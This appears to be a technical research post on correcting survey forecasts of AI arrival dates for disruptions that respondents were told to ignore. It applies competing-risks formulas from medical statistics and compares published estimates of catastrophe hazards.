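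A large nuclear war would clearly count as a major negative disruption to science. It is less clear whether a smaller nuclear conflict would count, since the use of a single weapon in a regional war could be horrifying but barely affect research elsewhere.

COVID-19 was a global disaster that closed laboratories and interrupted clinical trials, but many AI researchers could work from home, and the field kept advancing. Respondents might disagree about whether this was a major disruption, depending on whether they are thinking of science as a whole or only of AI. The disagreement makes little difference to the forecast, because a pandemic that hardly slows AI research would not change the date much. A much deadlier pandemic would be closer to the nuclear war.

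The chip shortage matters more. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could cut off the supply of new ones for years. The war would be a major negative event, but scientists in most countries would still be working, with fewer chips. A respondent who ignores the war presumably ignores the shortage too, while one who takes "scientific activity" literally would count both. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. On average, respondents expected the largest loss from halving the decline in computing costs, although their answers varied widely. If the respondents are right, a long shortage could change the date considerably.

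Whether a collapse in funding counts as a disruption depends on its cause. If investors pull out because of a banking crisis, the collapse comes from outside the field and looks like a disruption. If they pull out because AI has stopped improving, it is a symptom of slow progress. A respondent who ignored the second kind of collapse would leave out a reason to expect AI later, and the survey is meant to measure when respondents expect AI. Similarly, ICH doubts the value of asking what would have happened if patients who can't tolerate a drug had stayed on it, since their intolerance may itself be evidence that the drug won't help them. AI research has also been through several funding slumps, often called "AI winters," so some respondents may see another one as a normal part of how the field develops.

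A treaty banning advanced AI could leave the rest of science untouched. On a literal reading of the clause, human scientific activity would continue, so the forecast should account for the chance of such a treaty. A respondent who takes the clause to be about AI research would see the treaty as an extremely major disruption, but whether they consider it "negative" depends on what they think of advanced AI. The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" covers a ban on using existing machines, but it is less helpful with a ban on developing them.

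A deliberate slowdown by the laboratories is the least like a disruption, because the researchers would be choosing it. Most people would probably count it as part of the normal course of events, though the clause isn't explicit about this. The survey's questions about narrower tasks come closer to covering it, because respondents must ignore whether a top laboratory would choose to build the AI. That covers a laboratory that could build the AI but decides not to, though not slower research in the years before.

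Sandberg and Bostrom's narrower clause is easier to apply. COVID-19 didn't halt progress and a treaty isn't a catastrophe, so the forecast should allow for both kinds of event. Respondents have fewer judgments to make, although their forecasts have to account for more kinds of disruption.

These differences matter to anyone who later turns the answers into an unconditional forecast, because the correction should add back only the disruptions that respondents ignored. It is fairly safe to assume that respondents who followed the clause ignored a large nuclear war, but some of them may have allowed for a treaty by giving a later date. An analyst who then adjusts their forecasts for the risk of a treaty will count that risk twice.

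## Calculating the unconditional forecast when disruption is independent of AI progress

An analyst who knows which disruptions respondents ignored, and how likely those disruptions are, can adjust the forecast to include them. The calculation combines the undisturbed arrival curve, F(t), with the disruption-free probability, S(t). It is simplest if every disruption is a stopping disruption and independent of AI progress. Disruptions that only delay AI, or that share causes with AI progress, need a more complicated calculation.

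### The formula

Suppose again that AI has a constant hazard of 5% a year and disruption a constant hazard of 0.5%. Without disruption, AI would arrive during the tenth year in about 31 of 1,000 futures. By then, a disruption has happened in about 5% of all futures. That removes one or two of the 31 and leaves about 30 in which AI arrives that year.

Repeating this for every year up to t and adding the results gives the unconditional probability that AI has arrived by t. With ever shorter periods in place of years, the sum becomes an integral:

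I(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) S(s) ds

Here f(s) is the density of F, the slope of the undisturbed curve at time s. Multiplying it by S(s) keeps only the arrivals that no disruption has prevented. The integral adds up this product from now to t.

The formula uses S at the time of arrival, s, not at the deadline, t. If AI arrives in 2035 and a catastrophe follows in 2046, the forecast "AI by 2047" still comes true.

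*Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2006) gives the version that medical statisticians normally use. It multiplies the hazard of the event by the probability that neither it nor the competing event has happened yet. If the two events are independent, that probability is (1 − F(s)) × S(s). The hazard times 1 − F(s) is f(s), so the full product is f(s) × S(s) and the two versions agree.

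The medical version doesn't need independence, because doctors measure the hazard in the real world, among patients who might also die of something else. A survey with a disruption clause provides F instead. To apply F to the real world, an analyst has to assume that the risk of disruption doesn't change the pace of AI research before any disruption occurs. Putter and colleagues consider the equivalent assumption reasonable for the parts of a machine but rarely true of human diseases, which often share causes. AI and war may share causes too, so the results below are a baseline.

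The problem is much older than AI forecasting. In the 18th century, Bernoulli studied how eradicating smallpox would change death rates, which required removing one cause of death from real-world figures. Correcting for a disruption clause reverses this calculation by adding disruption back to survey forecasts that exclude it.

### Constant hazards

If the hazard of AI is a constant a, then f(s) = a e^(−as). If the hazard of disruption is a constant d, then S(s) = e^(−ds). Their product is a e^(−(a + d)s), and integrating it from 0 to t gives:

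I(t) = a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)t))

The part in the large brackets is the probability that either AI or a disruption has happened by time t. The fraction a/(a + d) is the share of those first events that are AI. Because the hazards are constant, this share is the same in every year, so a single fraction is enough.

With a at 5%, d at 0.5% and t at 20 years, the formula gives 90.9% × 66.7%, or 60.6%. Swapping a and d gives a 6.1% chance that a disruption comes first, which leaves a 33.3% chance that neither happens within the 20 years. The three figures should add up to 100%, which is a useful check on a spreadsheet.

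As t grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, which leaves the ceiling, a/(a + d), or 90.9% here.

Koller and colleagues state this formula for a hypothetical drug trial. Stegherr, Beyersmann and colleagues (2019), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, use it to estimate how many patients will have a given side effect when some will die first. They compare it with the common formula 1 − e^(−at), which ignores death and so implies that every patient will eventually have the side effect. For AI, the simpler formula gives the undisturbed arrival curve.

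### Two shortcuts and their errors

It is tempting to skip the integral. A reader might leave F(t) as it is, on the grounds that disruption is unlikely, or might multiply F(t) by S(t), since AI seems to need both technical success and an undisturbed world. With the same hazards as before, the results for 20 years are:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F(t) | 63.2% | AI would arrive within 20 years if nothing could stop it |
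| F(t) × S(t) | 57.2% | AI arrives within 20 years, and no disruption happens in those 20 years |
| I(t) | 60.6% | AI arrives within 20 years, before any disruption |

The uncorrected figure includes 632 of every 1,000 futures. In 572 of these, no disruption occurs during the 20 years. In another 34, AI arrives first and a disruption follows within the 20 years. In the remaining 26, the disruption comes first.

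Multiplying by S(t) makes the forecast worse here than leaving it alone, because the product wrongly leaves out the 34 futures, while the uncorrected figure wrongly includes only the 26. In the opening example of 100 futures, the product would have been 40% instead of the correct 45%.

Over long periods, the product stops making sense as a forecast of AI's arrival. With these hazards, it rises to about 72% after 48 years and then falls to 60% after 100 years, but the chance that AI has already arrived can't fall over time. The product falls because of the declining chance of getting through the whole period without a disruption, which is worth knowing but is different from the chance that AI has arrived.

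The uncorrected figure can also give impossible results when the competing event is common. Putter and colleagues followed 329 men with HIV to see which would come first, an AIDS diagnosis or a more dangerous form of the virus. When they estimated each probability as if the other event could not happen first, they got 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the more dangerous form after 13 years. These add up to 106%, even though only one of the two can come first. The correct estimates were 40.8% and 37.5%.

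### Converting survey points

Published surveys don't give a formula for F, only a few points on a curve. The integral then becomes a short sum:

1. Split the time from the survey date into intervals that end at the published points.
2. Find how much F rises in each interval.
3. Multiply each rise by S at the interval's midpoint.
4. Add the results up to the year of interest.

This is close to what medical statisticians do with patient records. In the HIV study, the first AIDS diagnosis came after 1.44 years, when 309 men were still being followed and had had neither event. Putter and colleagues multiplied 1/309 by 97.2%, their estimate of the chance of having had neither event until then, and added the result to the running total. Their intervals were so short that it made no difference where in each one they took that probability. Survey intervals can last decades, so the choice matters,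 and the midpoint is a reasonable compromise.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also marks 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110 on the same curve. The table starts in 2023 and converts these four forecasts using disruption hazards of 0.2% and 1% a year. These are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, since estimating the real hazard is a separate problem. A 0.2% hazard implies a 5% chance of a stopping disruption by 2047 and a 16% chance by 2110, while a 1% hazard implies 21% and 58%.

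| Interval | Rise in F (points) | Years to midpoint | S at 0.2% | Points kept | S at 1% | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2027 | 10 | 2 | 99.6% | 10.0 | 98.0% | 9.8 |
| 2027–2031 | 10 | 6 | 98.8% | 9.9 | 94.2% | 9.4 |
| 2031–2047 | 30 | 16 | 96.9% | 29.1 | 85.2% | 25.6 |
| 2047–2110 | 30 | 55.5 | 89.5% | 26.8 | 57.4% | 17.2 |

Adding the unrounded values in the first three rows gives the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2047. It is 48.9% with a 0.2% hazard and 44.8% with a 1% hazard, compared with 50% in the survey. Including the last row gives the chance by 2110, which is 75.7% with the lower hazard and 62.0% with the higher one, compared with 80% in the survey.

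The survey curve gives a 20% chance that HLMI arrives after 2110 or never. With a 1% annual hazard, the chance of reaching 2110 without a disruption is only 42%, so arrivals after 2110 can add at most about eight percentage points to the unconditional forecast. The chance that HLMI ever arrives is therefore about 70% at most, and the forecast never reaches 90%.

Using S at the start and end of each interval, instead of the midpoint, shows how far off the midpoint results could be. Using the start assumes that all arrivals come as early as possible and gives an upper limit, while using the end gives a lower limit. For a 1% hazard, the limits are 42.4% and 47.3% by 2047, and 55.0% and 70.9% by 2110. For a 0.2% hazard, they are 48.4% and 49.4% by 2047, and 73.6% and 78.0% by 2110. The true figures are probably much closer to the midpoint results, since a smooth curve spreads arrivals across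 each interval.

The method doesn't require a constant disruption hazard. A forecaster who expects the next 20 years to be unusually dangerous can use an S that falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and read its value at each midpoint.

A simulation can replace the sums. A program repeatedly draws an arrival time for AI from F and, separately, a disruption time from S, then counts how often AI arrives before both the disruption and the deadline. *Understanding competing risks*, a guide to simulating such data, accepts that drawing the two times independently and keeping the earlier one is "computationally correct," though it objects to treating them as real quantities because nobody ever observes both. With 10,000 simulated futures, the answer will usually be within about one percentage point of the exact one.

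The example starts in 2023 because respondents answered then. A forecast that reuses the curve in a later year should count disruption risk only from that year and remove the probability that F assigned to HLMI arriving earlier, because the years in between passed without disruption or HLMI.

### How far the median moves

With either hazard, the chance by 2047 is below 50%, so the median comes later than 2047. How much later depends on the shape of the curve between 2047 and 2110. The curve rises by 30 percentage points over those 63 years, but the four points give almost no information about how that rise is spread, so a reader has to guess.

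One option is a straight line, with F rising by about half a point a year. Another is a constant hazard of about 1.5% a year within the interval, which makes F rise by 0.7 points a year at first and 0.3 near the end.

| Disruption hazard | Median, straight line | Median, constant hazard within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2047 | 2047 |
| 0.2% a year | 2049 | 2049 |
| 1% a year | 2062 | 2057 |

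At the lower hazard, the choice does not change the median when rounded to the nearest year. At the higher hazard, it changes the median by five years, even though the survey points and the disruption hazard stay the same. The four points alone are only enough to place the median between 2047 and 2110.

The earlier date is more believable. Between 2031 and 2047 the curve rises by almost two points a year. A straight line after 2047 would mean a sudden drop to a quarter of that rate, and an average of many smooth curves is unlikely to bend so sharply. The curve probably keeps rising fairly quickly for some years after 2047, which would put the median at 2057 or slightly earlier.

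With the constant 3% hazard for HLMI used earlier, the same 1% disruption hazard moved the median by only about four years. Without disruption, that curve is steeper than the survey curve and reaches 80% in 2077, 33 years earlier. Disruption lowers the probability at the median by about five points in both cases, but making up five points takes only a few years on a steep curve and a decade or more on a flat one.

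A median therefore overstates or understates the effect of disruption, depending on how steep the curve is. The probability of HLMI by a fixed year depends less on how the curve is filled in. With a 1% hazard, both ways of filling it in give a chance of about 45% by 2047 and 62% to 63% by 2110. When only a few survey points are available, the converted probabilities are more reliable than a new median, which is only a rough figure.

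*Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (2020) uses simulations and real trial data to compare methods for predicting side effects, and concludes that ignoring competing events does more harm than falsely assuming constant hazards. The same is true of forecasts of HLMI by 2110 when the disruption hazard is 1%. The constant-hazard formula, with 3% for HLMI, gives 73%, which is 11 points above the result from the survey curve, while ignoring disruption gives 80%, which is 18 points above it.

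With a disruption hazard of 0.2%, the constant-hazard formula instead has the larger error. Its forecast is 12 points too high, while a forecast that ignores disruption is only four points too high. If disruption is rare, getting the shape of the AI curve right matters more than correcting for the disruption clause.

### A quick estimate of the loss

A reader who wants to know whether the correction is worth making can estimate it without splitting the curve into intervals. The loss, F(t) − I(t), is the probability that AI would have arrived by t but a disruption came first. For an arrival at time s, the chance of an earlier disruption is 1 − e^(−ds), which is close to d × s when that product is small. Averaging over all of the arrivals by time t gives:

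loss ≈ d × F(t) × (mean arrival time among arrivals by t)

In the example with hazards of 5% and 0.5%, arrivals within 20 years happen after 8.4 years on average. The estimated loss is 0.5% × 63.2% × 8.4, or 2.6 percentage points, and the exact loss is also 2.6.

In the HLMI curve, the interval midpoints give a mean arrival time of 11.2 years among arrivals by 2047 and 27.8 years among arrivals by 2110.

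| Year | Disruption hazard | Quick estimate of the loss (points) | Loss from the interval method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 0.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2047 | 1% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 2110 | 0.2% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 2110 | 1% | 22.3 | 18.0 |

The estimate is always too large, because d × s keeps growing in proportion to time while a probability can't exceed 100%. The error is small as long as the hazard times the mean arrival time is below about 10%. In the last row that product is 28%, and the estimate is four percentage points too high.

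For larger risks, it is better to multiply F(t) by S at the mean arrival time. With a 1% hazard, this gives 60.6% by 2110, fairly close to the 62.0% from the interval method, while the shortcut F(t) × S(t) gives 33.5%. The shortcut uses the probability that the world is still undisturbed at the deadline, whereas the better approximation uses the probability that it is undisturbed when AI typically arrives.

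The estimate also shows that multiplying F(t) by S(t) is worse than leaving it uncorrected if AI tends to arrive in the first half of the period. The uncorrected figure is off by roughly d × F(t) × the mean arrival time, and the product by roughly d × F(t) × the time between the mean arrival and the deadline. For HLMI by 2047, the mean arrival is just before the halfway point, so the errors are nearly equal, at 5.2 and 5.5 points for a 1% hazard. For HLMI by 2110, they are 18 and 28 points.

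The disruption clause matters more to someone with a later mean arrival time, because there is more time for disruption to happen first. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers to the HLMI question were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. With a 1% disruption hazard, the 50% would fall to 45% for someone who gave exactly those answers. For the same probabilities, about 15% of answers were later than 20, 50 and 100 years respectively. For someone who gave those three numbers, the 50% would fall to 37%.

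### Converting each respondent's curve before averaging

The published HLMI curve is an average of forecasts from people with very different expectations, so an analyst has to decide whether to correct the average or to correct each person's curve and then average. The order makes no difference in principle if the average is a plain mean of probabilities and the analyst uses the same S for everyone, because the correction then multiplies the probability of arrival in each year by the same number for every respondent.

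In practice, individual curves are still better because they give the average at every year, so nobody has to guess how the curve behaves between 2047 and 2110. Adamczewski has published the code and source data for the 2023 survey, so anyone who can run the code can do the calculation.

The order does matter for other kinds of average. Adamczewski takes the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean, though with very low confidence that this is an improvement. Suppose there are three respondents and a 1% chance of disruption each year. Ana expects a 55% chance of AI, all in year 5. Ben expects 60%, all in year 45, and Chen expects 90%, all in year 30. Their corrected probabilities of AI by year 50 are 52%, 38% and 67%, so the median is Ana's 52%.

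Correcting the median curve instead gives 44%. That curve stays at zero until year 30, when it jumps to 55%, and it reaches 60% in year 45. Most of that 60% comes from Ana's 55%, but the median curve places this probability 25 years later than Ana does, so the correction removes too much of it. The example is extreme, but the same error occurs on a smaller scale whenever respondents' curves cross.

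A median curve also tends to be steeper than a mean curve. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that the median curve reaches low probabilities later than the mean curve and high probabilities earlier, because a minority of very late forecasts lowers the mean. On a steeper curve, the same loss of probability delays the 50% date by fewer years.

Correcting individual answers is most important when a survey's headline figure mixes questions with and without a disruption clause. Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single curve with equal weight on each, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Because the FAOL question had no clause, correcting the combined curve would adjust the FAOL answers for disruption they may already account for. An analyst should correct the HLMI answers before combining them with the FAOL answers. AI Impacts plans to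 use his code for future rounds, so this could become a common problem.

When working with individual answers, one difficulty is that the gamma curve Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's answers can't always pass through all three points. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance by 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The curve puts almost all of the late or missing arrivals before year 150, so a disruption correction based on it would be too small. Adamczewski uses a more flexible type of curve that matches all three points exactly. This hardly changes the average, because most of the gamma fits are acceptable, but the exact fit is safer for correcting and comparing individual forecasts.

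## Choosing the probability of disruption

The calculations so far used round disruption hazards of 0.2% and 1% a year. A real forecast needs an estimate that covers the same events respondents ignored. The corrected forecast will still be too high if respondents ignored every large war and the analyst adds back only the risk of human extinction, and it will be too low if the analyst adds back events that would not have kept AI from arriving.

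Published forecasts rarely cover "major negative disruption" to science. Most estimate the probability of disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, a much narrower category.

### Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

One recent set comes from the expert panel that also supplied the AGI forecast with no disruption clause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The survey uses the 10% threshold and counts deaths among people alive at the start of the five years.

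Panel members gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the same panel's forecasts that assume neither scenario. The table gives the median expert's answers, with a dash where the two posts don't include a figure.

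| Catastrophe | AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI-related | No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause | Rapid | – | – | 15% |
| Any cause | No scenario | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The institute also calculated what share of the total risk each respondent attributed to AI. The median share among experts was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

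AI models give higher probabilities than the experts. In September 2026 the institute asked four leading models similar questions, and their median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 was 19% from any cause and 12.3% with AI as the proximate cause. No person or model has a track record on forecasts that run to 2100, so it is hard to say which group deserves more trust.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same threshold of 10% within five years. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put the total risk at 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' estimate as 20% by 2100.

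The highest of these forecasts comes from a question posted by the Metaculus user Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. It covers a fall of that size during any five-year period. The combined forecast was 30% in October 2024. By August 2025 it had risen to 35%, with a displayed range of 10% to 60%, and was still 35% that November.

The definition doesn't explain why this is so high. A net fall in population is harder to reach than the same percentage of deaths, because births replace some of the people who die. The difference must come mostly from who is forecasting and how. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the question closes in 2100, so few participants can expect to see their forecasts scored.

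### From "by 2100" to a yearly hazard

The formulas for an unconditional forecast need a hazard, while these forecasts give a total probability p over some number of years. With a constant hazard d, the chance of no catastrophe in t years is e^(−dt), and this must equal 1 − p. Solving for d gives:

d = −ln(1 − p) / t

The panel's 15% covers 2026 to 2100, so t is about 74 years. The natural logarithm of 0.85 is −0.163, so the hazard is 0.163 / 74, or 0.22% a year.

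Dividing 15% by 74 gives 0.20%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut is less accurate for larger probabilities. For the Metaculus forecast, it gives 0.47% a year instead of 0.58%, because the risk in later years applies only to futures that have not already had a catastrophe.

| Forecasters | When | Any cause by 2100 | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 9.05% | 0.12% |
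| Expert panel, no scenario | 2026 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | 15% | 0.22% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | 19% | 0.28% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 20% | 0.29% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 35% | 0.58% |

The highest hazard is about five times the lowest, even though all the forecasts use nearly the same definition. The range displayed on Metaculus, from 10% to 60%, is even wider, corresponding to hazards of 0.14% to 1.2% a year.

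Each of these hazards assumes the same risk every year, but the forecasters don't believe the risk is constant. If a group gave answers for more than one date, an analyst can calculate a separate hazard for each period. The expert panel's figures without a scenario imply a hazard of 0.18% a year until 2050 and ln(0.958 / 0.90) / 50, or 0.12% a year, for the following 50 years. The AI models' forecasts give a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe in the first 12 months, which is a seventh of their average annual rate up to 2100.

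The 2050 figure is therefore a better basis than the 2100 one for forecasting AI over the next 20 years or so. The choice makes little difference with the expert panel's figures. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years is 96.5% at the earlier rate and 97.2% at the average rate.

### Catastrophes that AI causes after it arrives

None of the hazards in the table should be used in the formula for I(t) without adjustment, because they all include catastrophes caused by AI. If a machine as capable as HLMI kills a tenth of humanity, HLMI has already arrived, so the forecast of its arrival was correct.

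Suppose AI arrives 20 years from now in all of 100 futures, and in ten of them it causes a catastrophe between then and 2100. The chance of AI within 20 years is 100%. An analyst who knows only the 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would convert it to 0.14% a year, apply that rate to the first 20 years too, and get a 97% chance of AI. The analyst would be double counting some futures, first as ones where AI arrives and again as ones where a catastrophe prevents it.

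A constant hazard moves part of the risk of AI-caused catastrophes into years before the AI exists. Catastrophes unrelated to AI don't cause this problem, because the formula already ignores any that come after AI arrives.

The 15% forecast is therefore particularly poorly suited to correcting an HLMI date. It assumes that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, which is close to HLMI, so most catastrophes between now and 2100 would come after HLMI. The panel's 10% forecast, which assumes no scenario, is a better starting point, but it still includes catastrophes caused by AI.

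To exclude AI-related catastrophes, we can subtract their 5% probability from the 10% for any cause, which leaves about 5%. This is approximate, partly because both kinds of catastrophe could happen in the same future. If the two are independent, the chance of a catastrophe from another cause has to be 5.3% for the total to reach 10%. Subtracting the hazards instead of the probabilities avoids this error. The panel's hazard is 0.142% for any cause and 0.069% for AI, which leaves 0.073% for other causes.

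A larger error can come from subtracting one median from another. The expert with the median forecast for any cause may not be the expert with the median forecast for AI. Three invented experts have the same medians as the panel's rapid scenario:

| Expert | Any cause | AI-related | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Eli | 15% | 3% | 12 points |
| Farah | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
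| Median | 15% | 10% | 12 points |

Subtracting the medians gives five points, but the median expert in this group sees a difference of 12 points. The right method is to subtract within each person's answers and then take the median, which requires the individual data. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the AI shares in a similar way, working out each respondent's ratio before taking the median. Its median share of 67% for rapid progress matches 10% divided by 15%, so subtracting the medians may not be far off in that case. For slow progress, dividing the 2% AI risk by the 30% share suggests a total of about 7%, but this is a guess because it also combines medians.

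The tournament shows how medians can fail to add up. The superforecasters' medians by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 0.05% for natural disasters other than disease. Adding 1.8% for engineered and natural pathogens, which Hadshar takes from a separate survey after the tournament, gives about 8%, while the superforecasters' direct answer for the total was 9.05%. The gap might come from other causes or just from adding medians.

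Subtracting one group's forecast from another's is worse. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the 20% total came from experts in several fields. The result would partly reflect disagreement between the groups, not just the difference between the risks.

With these cautions, subtracting the hazards gives fairly similar results for all the forecasts that have both figures:

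| Forecasters | Any cause, per year | Without AI-related catastrophes, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, no scenario | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| Four AI models | 0.28% | 0.11% |

Much of the disagreement in the totals was about AI. On everything else, these groups range only from 0.07% to 0.11% a year.

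The Metaculus forecast is harder to split. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes questions about what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. In mid-2025, forecasters gave a 22% chance that it would be nuclear war, and a companion question showed 10% for climate change or geoengineering. Together these make up about a third of the total hazard, or 0.19% a year out of 0.58%. Pandemics and other causes would add to that. If AI accounts for half of the total, as it does for the expert panel without a scenario, non-AI causes account for about 0.3% a year. This is a rough estimate because different people answered each question.

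Leaving out every AI-related catastrophe removes slightly too much risk. A system well short of HLMI could help somebody create a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic could end AI research before HLMI arrived. The correction should include any catastrophe that comes before HLMI, whether or not AI caused it. The forecasts don't separate catastrophes by timing, and some panel members doubted that anyone could separate them by cause, because they expected AI to play a part in every route to catastrophe. Based on the panel's figures without a scenario, the hazard before HLMI arrives should be between 0.07% and 0.14% a year, if it is constant. A risk that rises as AI improves needs a different calculation.

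### Events that a death toll misses

Even with AI-caused catastrophes removed, these estimates don't match the usual disruption clause. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population and the First World War killed fewer, so neither would count as a catastrophe in any of the forecasts above. A deep depression or a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips wouldn't count either. A permanent worldwide ban could stop AI without killing anyone, so it wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

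The threshold is also too broad in one respect, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, unlike extinction, might not end AI research for good. On the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), more than a thousand forecasters together gave extinction a 1% chance, or about 0.01% a year. On the Ragnarök questions, forecasters gave only a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. If the reduction were smaller, at least hundreds of millions of people would survive, and their descendants might eventually return to AI research.

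The 10% threshold is a reasonable match for Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 clause, which excluded only a global catastrophe that halts progress. Many respondents probably understood "major negative disruption" more broadly. One way to estimate the broad version is to count the two world wars as disruptions and divide by the number of years in the record. This gives a hazard of 1.6% a year if the record starts in 1900, and just under 1% if it starts in 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Counting the Great Depression as a third disruption since 1900 would raise the 1.6% to 2.4%.

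With only two events since 1900, the annual rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to almost 6%. The past may also be a poor guide, since nuclear weapons have probably made wars between great powers less likely but potentially far more destructive.

A world war can also advance computing. During the Second World War, British engineers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to help break German ciphers, and the US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables. Both world wars interrupted much other science, but the second probably brought forward the machines AI depends on. A future war might increase military spending on AI but also destroy chip factories. The 1% to 2% rate of wars therefore can't be used directly as a rate of setbacks to AI.

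The share of survey respondents who expect a war is not the probability of one, so it can't replace the historical record. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports on a United Nations survey of 1,300 people from government, business, civil society and the UN's own staff across 155 countries. About 36% expected large-scale war within one year, and 76% within seven years. If everyone in a group thought there was a 40% chance of war within a year, most or all of them would say they didn't expect one. Treating the 76% as a probability would give a hazard of 20% a year, more than ten times the rate of world wars since 1900.

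Forecasts with a low threshold for harm are just as unsuitable. In a University of Queensland study (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. That is over 2% a year for each risk. But a catastrophic outcome in the study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A loss of $100 billion is around a thousandth of the world's annual economic output and would hardly interrupt AI research.

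Wave 9 had a similar question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, or about 4% a year. This is more than 20 times the panel's hazard for a catastrophe from any cause over the same period. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would not necessarily delay the date when HLMI becomes feasible, because a developer can build a system that it is not allowed to release.

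For catastrophes that might stop AI permanently, the most suitable hazards here range from about 0.07% a year, based on the expert panel's figures, to about 0.3%, based on Metaculus's. Even the higher rate would take less than two percentage points off the survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Hazards of 1% or more come from counting events like the world wars, after which research resumed within a few years. Using those rates in the formula for disruptions that stop AI would wrongly treat such events as permanent stops.

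## Disruptions that delay AI, and disruptions linked to AI progress

The formula for I(t) covers only disruptions that stop AI for good, but a world war, a long chip shortage or a depression would more likely delay it. The formula also assumes that disruption is independent of the pace of AI research. That assumption became harder to believe in 2026, when people at the leading AI companies began calling for a slowdown because AI was advancing so fast.

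### Adding a delay to the formula

Suppose that at most one disruption happens and that, if it comes before AI, it postpones AI's arrival by L years. AI can then arrive by time t in two ways. Either no disruption comes first, which has probability I(t), or one does but AI was due early enough to arrive by t despite the delay. Adding the two gives:

P(AI by t) = I(t) + ∫₀^(t−L) f(u)(1 − S(u)) du

Here f(u) is again the slope of the undisturbed arrival curve, and 1 − S(u) is the chance that a disruption has happened by time u. The integral stops at t − L because a delayed arrival originally due after that would miss the deadline. If the deadline is less than L years away, the integral is zero, and a delay lowers the chance of arrival by the deadline as much as a permanent stop would.

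Suppose AI has an annual hazard of 5%, a disruption that would delay it by ten years has an annual hazard of 1%, and the deadline is 20 years away. Without disruption, AI would arrive by the deadline in 6,321 of 10,000 futures. In 5,823 of these, AI comes before any disruption. A disruption comes first in the other 498, but AI still arrives by year 20 in 175 of them because it was due within the first ten years. AI therefore meets the deadline in 5,998 futures, or 60.0%, compared with 63.2% if nothing disrupts science and 58.2% if a disruption stops AI for good.

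The integral equals F(t − L) − I(t − L), the loss that a stopping disruption would have caused by the earlier date, so it needs no new calculation. In the example, the integral is 39.3% − 37.6%, or 1.7 percentage points, which the analyst adds to the 58.2%.

| Years from the start | No disruption | Disruption delays AI by ten years | Disruption stops AI for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.3% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
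| 20 | 63.2% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| 40 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| 80 | 98.2% | 97.5% | 82.6% |

As the deadline moves later, the loss from a disruption that stops progress keeps growing, while the loss from one that delays it peaks at a little over three points and then shrinks. A delay can make only those arrivals due in the last ten years before the deadline miss it, and few arrivals are due late in the century.

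The two kinds of disruption have nearly the same effect on the median here. The median is 13.9 years away without disruption, 15.0 with a ten-year delay and 15.3 with a permanent stop. By year 15, the delay has prevented almost all the arrivals that a permanent stop would have. But a single delay of L years can never move the median by more than L years, however likely the disruption is.

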